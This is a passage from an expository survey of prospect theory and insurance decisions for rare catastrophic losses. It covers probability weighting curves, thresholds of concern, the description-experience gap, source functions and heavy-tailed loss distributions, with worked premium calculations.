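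These figures probably understate neglect of the risk. Respondents chose from a card that listed sixteen positive amounts and one option to remain uninsured, which may have prompted them to pay something. The fair premium for the rarest flood was only €6, and a person who offers less than that is not overweighting the risk. Choices were also somewhat erratic. Of the 982 people who were ever willing to pay, 46% at some point offered less for insurance when the flood became more likely.

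Some people may belong to neither group. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, an online experiment about hurricane insurance over several periods, 63% of participants made choices consistent with expected utility. They may have followed another rule that led to the same choices.

### Thresholds of concern

Kunreuther calls the probability above which people start to take a risk seriously the *threshold level of concern*, p*. A person who estimates the probability at or below p* treats it as zero. People set this threshold unconsciously, and it can differ between them, which would explain why some people bid zero and others bid very high amounts when facing the same 1% chance.

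Having a threshold may be reasonable if learning about insurance takes time and effort. In a model that Kunreuther and Mark Pauly proposed in 2004, people maximize expected utility but face a cost of searching for information about insurance, and they start searching only when they believe the risk exceeds their threshold. For the household with wealth of 150,000 and logarithmic utility, full cover against a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 100,000 is worth about 1.65, and the fair premium is 1. The household therefore gains at most 0.65 from buying the policy, which is less than the value of even a few minutes spent reading about it.

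At a 1 in 1,000 chance, the gain is about 65, so search costs are a much weaker explanation. They also cannot explain why people refuse insurance in experiments that tell them the probability, the loss and the price.

If people treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, restating a risk over a longer period should change their decisions. A 1% annual chance of a flood means a 33% chance of at least one flood in 40 years. Robinson and Botzen cite a 2006 study by Carmen Keller and colleagues in which people rated the risk higher when they saw the 40-year figure. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) consider this a promising way to encourage people to buy flood insurance, but leave open whether the effect lasts.

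Another possible remedy is to combine several unlikely losses in one policy, so that their total probability exceeds the threshold. Slovic and colleagues found that combining risks increased demand for insurance, but Paul Schoemaker and Kunreuther found in 1979 that it reduced demand.

### Composite prospect theory

A threshold at which weight suddenly becomes zero is hard to fit into the continuous curves of cumulative prospect theory. In *Composite Prospect Theory*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010) instead propose a curve that falls towards zero so quickly that, in practice, people ignore the rarest events. This curve combines the editing and weighting stages into one.

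Their case for a new curve rests on a result about the old ones. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2005) showed that infinite overweighting leads people to insure fully against losses of sufficiently low probability, even if the insurer charges more than the fair premium and adds a fixed cost. The logic is simplest for someone to whom each further unit of loss hurts at least as much as the one before. If the insurer's markup is θ, a unit of cover costs (1 + θ)p. It removes a unit of loss with a weight of w(p). The person therefore buys every available unit of cover whenever

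w(p)/p > 1 + θ

On the standard curves, w(p)/p has no upper limit, so for any markup there is a probability below which the person buys full cover. If the expected loss stays constant as the probability falls, as in Kunreuther's experiments, the policy is worth at least w(p)/p times that loss, which eventually exceeds any fixed cost too. Kunreuther found the opposite, that purchases dropped as the probability fell.

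With diminishing sensitivity to losses, Prelec's curve still leads to full insurance at low enough probabilities, but the Tversky-Kahneman curve does so only if γ is below β.

To reverse the prediction, al-Nowaihi and Dhami start from the two-parameter Prelec curve. When its γ is above 1, the curve bends the other way, and w(p)/p falls to zero as p does. Rablen (2023), in *Loss Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, points out that all the widely used formulas can describe either massive overweighting or neglect of tiny probabilities, depending on their parameters. But a person whose γ was above 1 at every probability would also underweight chances of 5% or 10%, which people usually overweight.

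The *composite Prelec function* avoids this by joining three Prelec curves, with γ below 1 in the middle and above 1 at both ends:

w(p) = exp[−(1/δ₀)(−ln p)^γ₀] for 0 < p ≤ a, with γ₀ > 1

w(p) = exp[−(1/δ)(−ln p)^γ] for a < p ≤ b, with γ < 1

w(p) = exp[−(1/δ₁)(−ln p)^γ₁] for b < p ≤ 1, with γ₁ > 1

As usual, w(0) is zero. The curves have to meet where they join, which fixes the lower joining point at

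a = exp[−(δ₀/δ)^(1/(γ₀ − γ))]

The same expression with δ₁ and γ₁ gives b. The upper curve makes people treat an almost certain event as certain. The lower curve still overweights probabilities just below a, and begins to underweight them at a smaller probability,

p₁ = exp[−δ₀^(1/(γ₀ − 1))]

For example, suppose the middle curve has γ = 0.68 and δ = 1, and the lower curve has γ₀ = 3 and δ₀ = 34.6. The curves meet at a probability of 1 in 100, and probabilities below about 1 in 360 are underweighted. With β = 0.71, a household would pay up to 187 to insure against a 1 in 100 chance of losing 10,000, but only 0.15 to insure against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000. The fair premium is 100 in both cases. The function can therefore reproduce a sharp drop in insurance purchases when the expected loss is constant.

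The composite function has six parameters instead of Prelec's two, so it can place the drop in weight almost anywhere. Experimental results differ on where the drop belongs. Theil found no drop at probabilities as low as 1 in 1,000, and most of Robinson and Botzen's homeowners would pay something at 1 in 10,000. A single composite curve also cannot describe both of the groups that McClelland and colleagues found. Fitting the people who bid zero at 1 in 100 requires a p₁ above that probability, while fitting those who bid too much requires one below it. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami accept that both types exist but believe that people who neglect small probabilities are more common.

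Combining the function with cumulative weighting can also leave almost no weight on the worst outcome of a disaster that varies in severity. Suppose a household has a 1 in 100 chance of a flood, and one flood in ten destroys the house. With the parameters in the example, total destruction has a weight of 0.00007 and lesser damage has a weight of 0.059. The household would buy insurance almost as if floods never destroyed houses. Some people may think this way, but none of these experiments tested whether they do.

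As further evidence of neglect, al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite drivers who run red lights. Avner Bar-Ilan calculated from Israeli data that this saves a driver one minute at most. The risk of a fatal injury alone would deter a risk-neutral driver who considered death at least as bad as losing 69 days. But nobody tells drivers the probability of a crash, and many may believe they are too skilled to have one, so they may be misjudging the probability rather than giving a known one too little weight.

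### Worry and strong feelings

Differences in worry may explain why some people ignore a risk that others pay heavily to avoid. *Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002), an earlier report on the experiment, found that people's degree of concern predicted whether they would pay nothing or far too much, while their estimates of the probability did not. In the 2012 analysis, worry had much more influence than subjective probability on how much people would pay when the probability was vague.

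Multiplying the vague probability by 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay. The standard curves also predict a weak response, but a stronger one than this. With sensitivity at 0.68, the weight rises about ninefold between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 on the one-parameter Prelec curve, and more than a hundredfold on the Tversky-Kahneman curve. The response may have been so weak partly because people did not trust or understand a vague probability, so the result does not show that they would ignore an exact one.

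Robinson and Botzen also found that homeowners who worried about floods, or expected to regret being uninsured, were willing to pay for insurance at lower probabilities. The two feelings together explained only about 2% of the variation in thresholds. Robinson and Botzen asked about these feelings after the insurance decisions, so some people may have given answers that justified their choices.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) tested whether strong feelings about an outcome make people less responsive to its probability. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of either a painful but harmless electric shock or a $20 penalty. The median answer for the penalty rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at a 99% chance, while the median for the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

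If feelings have this effect, they undermine prospect theory's assumption that w is the same for every outcome. Weights measured with small sums of money would then be a poor guide to how people respond to the possible loss of a home or a life. People who dread such a loss might pay a lot to avoid even a tiny chance of it, but see little benefit in making the loss ten times less likely.

A shock is more frightening than a $20 penalty, but it is also harder to price, which could also explain the experiment's result. People who don't know what avoiding a shock is worth to them may give similar answers at any probability, whatever they feel about it.

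Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. In a later experiment, the payment people demanded to accept a painful but harmless shock did not differ between a 1% and a 100% chance. People who read a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water also offered about the same amount to remove the risk whether it was the smaller one or ten times larger.

In another experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked 40 students to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most chose the money when the prize was certain, but most chose the kiss when the chance of winning was only 1%. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, repeated the experiment with several thousand people and did not find this reversal. Because a kiss is a pleasant outcome, the failed replication does not refute the results for shocks, but it leaves less reason to believe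 that strong feelings generally make people less sensitive to probability.

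## When the probability is not stated

Homeowners have seldom seen a figure such as 1 in 1,000 for their risk of flooding. Most people rely on experience or on their own judgment of how likely a flood is. Either can suggest a probability far from the true one, and the weighting function applies only to the probability a person has in mind.

### Choices from experience

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two options. Half the students read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, and each click drew one outcome at random from the option behind that button. These students could sample for as long as they liked at no cost, and then chose one option to play for real money. The table shows the percentage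 who chose the gamble in four of the problems.

| Choice | After a description | After sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss of 3, or 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Sure loss of 3, or 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Sure gain of 3, or 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Sure gain of 3, or 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |

Most students who read about the 10% chance of losing 32 avoided it, as prospect theory predicts, but most of those who learned about it by sampling took it. The two groups differ in the same way in the other rows, if the 20% chance of ending with nothing counts as the rare outcome in the 80% gambles. After sampling, students chose as if they gave rare outcomes less weight than their probabilities. Psychologists call this difference between the groups the *description-experience gap*.

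Greg Barron and Ido Erev had found the same pattern in 2003 with repeated choices. Their subjects also faced two unmarked buttons, but every click counted towards their earnings. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) reports that these subjects chose a 10% chance of losing 32 over a sure loss of 3 in 60% of 400 rounds. At that rate, the average subject suffered the large loss about 24 times, so ignorance of that loss cannot explain the preference.

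The gap is smaller on average than the 2004 results suggest. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by about 6,000 people, all from experiments in which people could sample the options freely before making a single choice. The share of choices for the option that a low weight on the rare event would favour differed by 9.7 percentage points between description and sampling. The share of choices that cumulative prospect theory predicted correctly differed by 13.4 points.

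The gap was about 20 percentage points for choices between a gamble and a sure amount, and it grew as the rare event became rarer. Deciding whether to buy insurance is such a choice, since the premium is a sure loss. But "rare" in this research means a probability of 20% or less, and the rarest outcome in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment had a probability of 2.5%.

### Why rare events get less weight

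The largest cause is that people draw too few outcomes before choosing. In the pooled experiments, the median person drew 20, or 14 when one option was a sure amount. In 36% of cases, at least one possible outcome never appeared in the person's draws.

Small samples also mislead people who do see the rare event. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of a loss, about 392 will see fewer than the expected two losses and 323 will see more. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, all 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

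For a catastrophe, the problem is much worse. If the yearly chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000 and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no flood in 30 years is

0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.97

If the chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000 each year, about 97% of people will see no flood in 30 years, and a person would have to watch for 693 years to have an even chance of seeing one. If each household takes its own 30-year record as the probability, almost all of them will put the chance at zero, and overweighting cannot raise it because w(0) = 0. The remaining 3% will put the chance at 1 in 30 or more. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, a household that believes it has a 1 in 30 chance of losing 100,000 would pay up to about 6,200 for full cover, which is 62 times the fair premium. Experience alone could therefore divide people into those who ignore a risk and those who overpay, even if they all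 had the same weighting curve.

Real homeowners learn about risks from the news and their neighbours as well as from their own experience. But neighbours add little information about floods, because everyone in a valley has lived through the same years without one.

This knowledge also limits what the sampling experiments can show. Hadar and Fox point out in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* (2009) that the two groups differ in what they know as well as how they learn it. A description lists every possible outcome, whereas a student who has sampled seven zeros has no reason to suspect a loss of 32. Wulff and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Mohammed Abdellaoui, Olivier L'Haridon and Corina Paraschiv, who showed subjects the full list of outcomes after sampling. Those subjects still overweighted rare events, but less than subjects who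 read the probabilities. A homeowner who has never seen a flood but knows that floods happen is more like these subjects than like the student who saw only zeros.

A second possible cause is recency, the tendency to give the latest outcomes more weight than earlier ones, since rare events are seldom among the latest. In Hertwig and colleagues' data, the average payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. But Wulff and colleagues found recency only in experiments that let people decide when to stop sampling. They found none when the experimenter fixed the number of draws, even though those samples were often longer and harder to remember. This suggests that recency comes more from how people decide to stop, for instance just after a striking outcome, than from fading memory. People can't choose when to stop experiencing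 floods, so these experiments are weak evidence that recency matters for disasters.

The hardest cause to establish is a true difference in weighting, where people give a frequency they have seen less weight than the same probability stated in writing. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explains the gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that it does not explain all of it, and the meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues supports them. In the 3,681 choices where the frequency a person had seen was within 10% of the true probability, a gap remained, and it appeared in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately.

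A remaining gap does not necessarily mean that people underweight what they have seen. Of 32 published analyses of weighting after experience, 12 found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, three found overweighting that was weaker than after description, one found nearly undistorted weights, and two were inconclusive. Wulff and colleagues' own estimates of the weights are close to the observed frequencies when one option is a sure amount, but they advise treating these estimates with caution. People may not use probabilities at all in such choices. They could instead average the outcomes they have seen from each option and pick the option with the better average.

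If the household facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of loss weighted that probability accurately instead of overweighting it, the most it would pay for insurance would fall from 439 to 39. It would then refuse fair insurance, so the prediction changes even without underweighting.

### Experience when the probability is known

If people know the probability and know that it does not change, they learn nothing new about the risk from another quiet year or another flood. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly tested whether experience still affects the choice to insure. They asked 1,346 adults in Florida to imagine owning a house worth $100,000 for ten periods, with a 4% chance in each period of a hurricane that would cause $50,000 of damage. In every period, participants chose whether to insure, at a premium of $1,600, $2,000 (the fair premium) or $2,400.

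About 60% of people bought insurance in every period, 9% never did, and 31% switched at least once. A loss made some of the uninsured switch. Among people without insurance in period 8, 37% of those hit by a hurricane bought cover for the next period, compared with 22% of those not hit. For period 2, the figures were 29% and 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the response to the period 8 hurricane came from people who had bought insurance before. Of the 33 who had never bought it and then suffered a loss in period 8, only four bought it in period 9.

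Periods without a hurricane had little effect on whether insured participants kept their cover. Among those who had cover in period 8 and saw no hurricane, fewer than 4% dropped it. This is evidence against the idea that people soon tire of paying for insurance when they have no losses to claim for, but a ten-period game is weak evidence of what people do after decades without a flood.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether experience weakens the effect of stating a risk over a longer period, such as describing a 1% yearly chance of a flood as a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years. In five of their six experiments, participants decided in each of 15 rounds whether to accept a small sure loss or a 1% chance of a large one, and then learned whether the large loss had occurred. In the first experiment, participants started with $95, the sure loss was $0.45, and the large loss was $45.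 One in every hundred participants, picked at random, played for real money.

When the choice concerned flood insurance, 62% of those who saw the one-year figure bought insurance in the first round. The 30-year figure raised this by 15 percentage points, and the increase lasted through all 15 rounds. Among people from flood-prone American counties, 72% bought insurance with the one-year figure. The 30-year figure added only 6 points for this group, and that increase disappeared in the round just after a flood.

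A threshold of concern fits this effect better than the weighting curve, which predicts the opposite. With the 1992 parameters, a person would pay up to 2.6 times the expected loss to remove a 1% chance of loss, but slightly less than the expected loss to remove a 26% chance. Under the curve, someone who thought in terms of 30 years should therefore be less willing to insure at a fair price.

Some participants may also have compared a one-year premium with a 30-year probability. To test this, Chaudhry and colleagues showed some people in the flood-prone counties both the one-year and the 30-year probability. Over all rounds, these people bought insurance at a rate about 3 percentage points higher than those who saw only the one-year probability and 2 points lower than those who saw only the 30-year probability. This confusion therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

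People also respond weakly to the length of the period. A 26% chance over 200 years implies a yearly risk about one-twentieth of that implied by a 26% chance over 10 years. Yet in the last experiment, which used chances from 1% to 87%, lengthening the period from 10 years to 200 reduced purchases by only about 10 points on average.

For the rarest disasters, a longer period may not help much. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes only 3% over 30 years and 18% over 200 years, which is far longer than anyone owns a house. Chaudhry and colleagues warn that people may disregard a period that seems unreasonably long. They left tests outside the laboratory to later research.

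### Judging the probability

When people have neither a stated figure nor much experience, they have to judge the probability for themselves. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, proposed a *two-stage model* for such cases. A person first judges the probability P(A) of an event A, and then weights the judged probability as if someone had stated it:

W(A) = w(P(A))

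If a flood, A, would cause a loss x, its value is w⁻(P(A))v(x).

Fox and Tversky assume that the judgments follow *support theory*, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A fuller description usually raises the judged probability. For example, a person may think a house is more likely to be destroyed by "a flood, a storm, a fire or an earthquake" than by "a disaster", although "a disaster" includes all four. The weighting function then transforms a judged probability that already depends on the wording.

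Fox and Tversky tested the two-stage model with bets on the 1995 professional basketball playoffs and on the movements of a simulated economy. Subjects both priced the bets and judged the probabilities. Suppose several bets each pay the same prize, and exactly one of them must win. Under expected utility, a risk-averse person's prices for the bets cannot add up to more than the prize, but the subjects' prices did. The two-stage model allows this because judged probabilities for the separate events can add up to more than 1, and weighting then inflates the small ones further.

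An error in judging the probability can matter more than the probability weighting. Suppose the true chance of losing 100,000 is 1 in 1,000, so the fair premium is 100. The table uses the 1992 parameters to show the most a household would pay for insurance, depending on what it believes about that chance.

| Judged probability | Weight | Maximum premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 2,555 |
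| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0084 | 439 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 73 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00035 | 12 |

A household that judges the chance of a flood to be 1 in 10,000 may weight the flood at 17 times that probability and still refuse insurance at the fair price. An outsider who saw only the refusal might conclude that the household underweights small probabilities.

For small probabilities, the maximum premium is roughly proportional to P^(γ/β), so with the 1992 parameters each tenfold error in P changes the premium about sixfold. Raising the judged probability from ten times too low to ten times too high multiplies the premium by 35. In the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates of γ runs from 0.55 to 0.83. If the judged probability is correct and β is 0.88, lowering γ from the top of that range to the bottom raises the premium by a smaller factor, less than nine, from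 about 150 to 1,280.

Errors of this size do occur. Barron and Yechiam cite a survey in which American teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6% on average, when the true figure was about 0.04%. In another, Americans estimated that 38% of smokers would get lung cancer, when the actual figure was between 6% and 13%. Estimates of rare events may be too high partly because of simple error. A guess at a 1 in 1,000 chance has far more room to be too high than too low, so careless answers raise the average.

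The two-stage model says that people act on such estimates. If so, they would overestimate the probability of a rare danger, overweight that estimate, and insure heavily. Barron and Yechiam found that people may not act on their estimates. In their study, 24 students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. After each of the last 50 choices, the students estimated the chance that the large loss would come up next. Their average estimate was 27%, although they had seen the loss in only about 16% of rounds. With the 1992 parameters, a 27% chance of losing 20 is as bad as a sure loss of about 5, so they should have taken the sure loss of 3, but they chose the gamble 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the probability of the large loss and yet chose as if they underweighted it.

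After a loss, students' estimates and choices even moved in opposite directions. They put the chance of a second loss at 18%, compared with 28% after a round without one, but over the whole experiment they became more cautious, choosing the gamble 56% of the time instead of 77%. Students who gave higher estimates did tend to gamble less. Still, a survey of people's beliefs about floods could be a poor guide to whether they will insure, even if the weighting curve is exactly right.

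### Weights that depend on the kind of uncertainty

The two-stage model uses one weighting function for every event, whether it is a draw from an urn, a football match or an earthquake. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg had already described a choice that conflicts with this. As Heath and Tversky (1991) retell it, one box holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and another holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportions. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either box, which implies that they consider red and green equally likely in both. Yet they would rather bet on the box with known proportions. A judged probability of one half therefore has more weight in a bet on that box. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves *ambiguity*, and a dislike of it *ambiguity aversion*.

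Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2011), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, handle this by giving each source of uncertainty its own weighting function, which they call a *source function*. For an event E from source S, such as river levels or the stock market,

W(E) = w_S(P(E))

Here P(E) is inferred from people's choices rather than their stated estimates. If someone is equally willing to bet that tomorrow's temperature will be above 20 degrees or below it, each event has a probability of one half for that person. Splitting each event the same way gives quarters, then eighths. Once the probabilities are known, researchers can work out w_S from the amounts the person will pay for the bets. A low curve for winning bets means the person dislikes that source of uncertainty, and a flat one means they hardly distinguish between likely and unlikely events.

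Source functions can describe responses to vague disaster risks that a single weighting curve cannot. A source function that is nearly flat for vague probabilities would explain why people in the experiment by Schade and colleagues barely responded to a thousandfold increase in probability. The same people could still respond normally to stated odds. *Source Theory* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea into a general theory of ambiguity.

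This flexibility means that a function measured for one source is of little use for predicting responses to another. Even for one source, the response can depend on what else a person is considering. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found ambiguity aversion when people evaluated a clear bet and a vague one together, but it seemed to disappear when they evaluated either one alone. A homeowner who considers flood insurance by itself might therefore show none of the aversion to vague risks that appears in a side-by-side comparison.

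Measurement is also difficult at the probabilities that matter for catastrophes. Reaching a chance of about 1 in 1,000 by repeated halving takes ten steps, and errors can build up from one step to the next. Without such measurements, a refusal to insure has at least two explanations. The household may believe that a flood is almost impossible, or it may know the true chance and give it almost no weight. Better information about the risk could change the decision in the first case but would do little in the second.

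## How very large losses are valued

In prospect theory, diminishing sensitivity makes the value function convex for losses, so it falls steeply at first and then flattens. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, losing a second million hurts 84% as much as losing the first, and losing a tenth hurts 67% as much. With the meta-analytic average of 0.71, the figures are 64% and 37%. This flattening works against the overweighting of small probabilities, because the rarest losses are often also the largest.

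### The highest premium a person would pay

Suppose a household faces a loss L with probability p and can remove the risk by paying a premium P. If it counts the premium as a loss too, the highest premium it will pay is the one with the same value as the risk:

−λP^β = −w(p)λL^β

Since λ cancels, this gives

P = w(p)^(1/β) × L

The fair premium is 100 for the household with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000. The table shows the most the household would pay under three sets of assumptions, and the weight at which that maximum would be exactly 100.

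| Assumptions | Weight of a 1 in 1,000 chance | Weight needed to pay 100 | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 estimates | 0.0084 | 0.0023 | 439 |
| Meta-analytic averages, linear in log odds | 0.0089 | 0.0074 | 129 |
| Meta-analytic averages, one-parameter Prelec | 0.024 | 0.0074 | 529 |

The first two rows have almost the same weight, so the drop from 439 to 129 comes almost entirely from the stronger curvature of the value function.

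A person pays more than the fair premium whenever w(p) is larger than p^β. If a loss becomes ten times larger and ten times less likely, the expected loss stays the same, but the value of the loss grows by a factor of 10^β. That factor is 7.6 with the 1992 exponent and 5.1 with the meta-analytic one. The premium rises only if the weight falls by a smaller factor. On the 1992 curve the weight falls by a factor of 4.9, so overpayment grows. In the second row of the table the two changes nearly cancel, and in the third the weight falls so slowly that the premium rises steeply.

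The way experimenters ask their questions affects the value exponent as well as likelihood sensitivity. Imai and colleagues found that reported exponents are 0.25 higher, on average, in studies using choice lists than in studies using single choices. Like the lower sensitivity in choice-list studies, the higher exponent raises the predicted premium. For example, if single choices gave an exponent of 0.62 and a sensitivity of 0.74, the average differences would imply values of 0.87 and 0.57 for choice lists. With the linear in log odds formula, the household's highest premium would be about 25 using the single-choice values and over 1,000 using the choice-list values.

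Convexity also makes partial insurance unattractive when the price is proportional to the amount of cover. A person with a convex value function prefers full cover or none, because half cover adds a sure loss and still leaves a large possible one. Under expected utility, by contrast, a risk-averse person often prefers partial cover when the insurer charges more than the fair premium.

### Losses with no clear upper limit

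Some disasters have no obvious worst case. Researchers often describe their size with a *power law*, in which the chance that the loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = x^(−a) for x ≥ 1

The smallest loss is the unit of measurement, and a is the *tail index*. A lower index makes extreme losses more likely. With an index of 1.5, multiplying a threshold by ten makes a loss about 32 times less likely to exceed it. The expected loss is finite for any a above 1.

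In cumulative prospect theory, each extra bit of loss at size x adds βx^(β−1) to the disvalue (before multiplying by λ), and counts with the weight of the chance that the loss exceeds x. The total disvalue is therefore

D = λ ∫ w(P(X > x)) βx^(β−1) dx

taken over all x from zero upwards. On the Tversky-Kahneman curve, w(p) is close to p^γ for tiny probabilities, so for large losses the expression inside the integral is proportional to x^(β − 1 − aγ). Its integral is finite only if

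aγ > β

With the 1992 values for losses, the disvalue is finite only if the tail index is above 0.88/0.69, or about 1.28. If the index is between 1 and 1.28, the expected loss is finite but the disvalue is infinite, and a person who followed the theory would give up any sum to escape the risk. With the meta-analytic averages, the threshold falls to about 1.04. The disvalue remains infinite even if the disaster has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, because the lower probability multiplies every weight in the tail by roughly the same constant.

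On the one-parameter Prelec curve, the disvalue is infinite for every tail index a. The weight of exceeding x is exp[−(a ln x)^γ], while the value of the loss grows as exp(β ln x). Because γ is below 1, β ln x eventually exceeds (a ln x)^γ, however large a is. Even with a tail index of 3 and the meta-analytic averages for the other parameters, once losses pass about 8,000 times the smallest one, each further tenfold range of losses adds more disvalue than the one before.

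These results are the counterpart for losses of a very old puzzle about gains. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. The expected prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a small sum to play. Bernoulli's solution was the diminishing utility of money. Blavatskyy (2005), in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, showed that probability weighting brings the puzzle back. The value of the game is approximately

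(2^γ − 1) × Σ 2^((α − γ)n)

summed over every n from 1 upwards. The sum is finite only if α, the exponent for gains, is below γ. In six of the eight studies that Blavatskyy compared, α was higher, so their parameters imply that people would pay any price to play. The later meta-analytic averages for gains are 0.67 for α and 0.68 for γ, almost exactly on the boundary.

Rieger and Wang (2006) proved in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox* that a lottery can have infinite subjective value even when its expected value is finite. The problem is therefore not limited to games like St. Petersburg, whose infinite expected prize nobody can offer. Their general condition also applies to losses, where every distribution with a finite expected loss has finite disvalue if β is below the exponent that governs the weighting curve near zero. Both sets of loss estimates in their comparison,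 including the 1992 set, fail this condition.

Expected utility has a similar problem with catastrophes. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) recall Martin Weitzman's argument that cost-benefit analysis breaks down for climate risks with heavy tails. This happens because utility falls ever faster as consumption approaches zero, whereas in prospect theory the value function flattens for large losses and the infinite values come from the probability weights.

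Tail indices near the threshold of 1.28 do occur. *Characteristics, Cause, and Severity Analysis for Hazmat Transportation Risk Management* fits a power law to the deaths in 370 fatal accidents in the transport of hazardous materials. The 95% confidence interval for the index runs from 1.23 to 1.38, which includes the threshold. The deadliest accident killed 58 people, though, so the data cannot show whether the same law holds for thousands of deaths.

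Every real loss has an upper limit, which keeps its disvalue finite, but the disvalue can depend heavily on that limit. Suppose a loss has a tail index of 1.1 and a minimum of 1. If it cannot exceed a million, the expected loss is 8.5, and a person with the 1992 parameters would pay up to about 51 to avoid it. Raising the limit to a billion increases the expected loss by only 15%, to 9.7, but almost triples the most the person would pay, to about 150. An analyst using prospect theory to value such a risk would need to know the worst case far more accurately than one using the expected loss.

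### Proposed repairs

Rieger and Wang consider four ways to avoid infinite values. The simplest is to apply the theory only to risks whose tails fall off quickly, which leaves out many of the catastrophes of interest. Another is to require β to be below γ, but this contradicts most estimates they reviewed.

They also propose a new weighting function with a finite slope at zero. In its one-parameter version,

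w(p) = (4 − 4b)p³ − (6 − 6b)p² + (3 − 2b)p

where b lies between 0 and 1 and lower values bend the curve more. Near zero, the weight is at most three times the probability. This removes the infinity, but at the cost of making the theory predict neglect of the rarest losses. With β at 0.88, the household would pay less than 136 to remove its 1 in 1,000 risk. For a 1 in a million chance, it would pay little more than half the fair premium at most.

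The remaining option is a value function with a floor. One candidate is the exponential form, which about 12% of the estimates in the meta-analysis use:

v(x) = −(λ/μ)(1 − e^(−μ|x|)) for losses

However large the loss, its value never falls below −λ/μ. This bound keeps disvalue finite with any weighting curve, but it also limits the premium a household would pay. If μ is 1/100,000 and the weights follow the 1992 curve, the household would pay up to about 530 to insure against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000. At the same probability, it would pay no more than about 850 to insure against a loss of 10 million, although the fair premium is 10,000. With the 1992 power function, it would pay almost 44,000 to insure against the larger loss. Choices between small gambles provide little evidence about which form is right for huge losses because, as Imai and colleagues point out, a conversion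 between the two forms holds only over a narrow range of stakes.

The composite curve that al-Nowaihi and Dhami proposed falls towards zero faster than any power of p, so it also makes the disvalue of a power-law loss finite for every tail index and resolves the St. Petersburg paradox.

### Ruin and shared losses

The power function gives no special weight to losing everything. With the 1992 parameters, the most a household would pay to insure against a 1 in 1,000 risk is always 4.4 times the fair premium, whether the loss would leave it with most of its wealth or almost none. Under expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, that multiple depends on how much wealth would be left, as the table shows for a household that owns 150,000.

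| Possible loss | Fair premium | Highest premium, logarithmic utility | Highest premium, prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 44 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 165 | 439 |
| 149,000 | 149 | 750 | 654 |

Kahneman and Tversky recognized in 1979 that the value function for losses, which is usually convex, might not be convex near a critical loss. They wrote that a person's aversion to losing money may increase sharply near the amount that would force them to sell their house. The value function is concave in that region, so each further unit of loss hurts more than the one before. This could greatly affect insurance decisions, because concavity and the overweighting of small probabilities both make people more cautious.

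The curve may flatten again beyond the point of ruin. A household that owns 150,000 has little more to lose if a court orders it to pay a million instead of 200,000. The value function for very large losses may therefore be convex, then concave, then almost flat, a shape that no single exponent can describe.

Few experiments have tested very large losses. Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, asked 91 people, mostly students in Rome, to name the sure loss that was as bad as a 5% chance of losing up to €10,000. The losses were hypothetical. The average exponent was 0.98, so value was almost proportional to money, and the median weight on the 5% chance was 0.11. A person with the median values would pay about €1,100 to remove a 5% chance of losing €10,000, over twice the fair premium. The average exponent suggests that diminishing sensitivity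 may be weaker for large losses than the meta-analytic average implies. But each person's exponent was estimated from only six answers, and a loss of €10,000 need not be ruinous.

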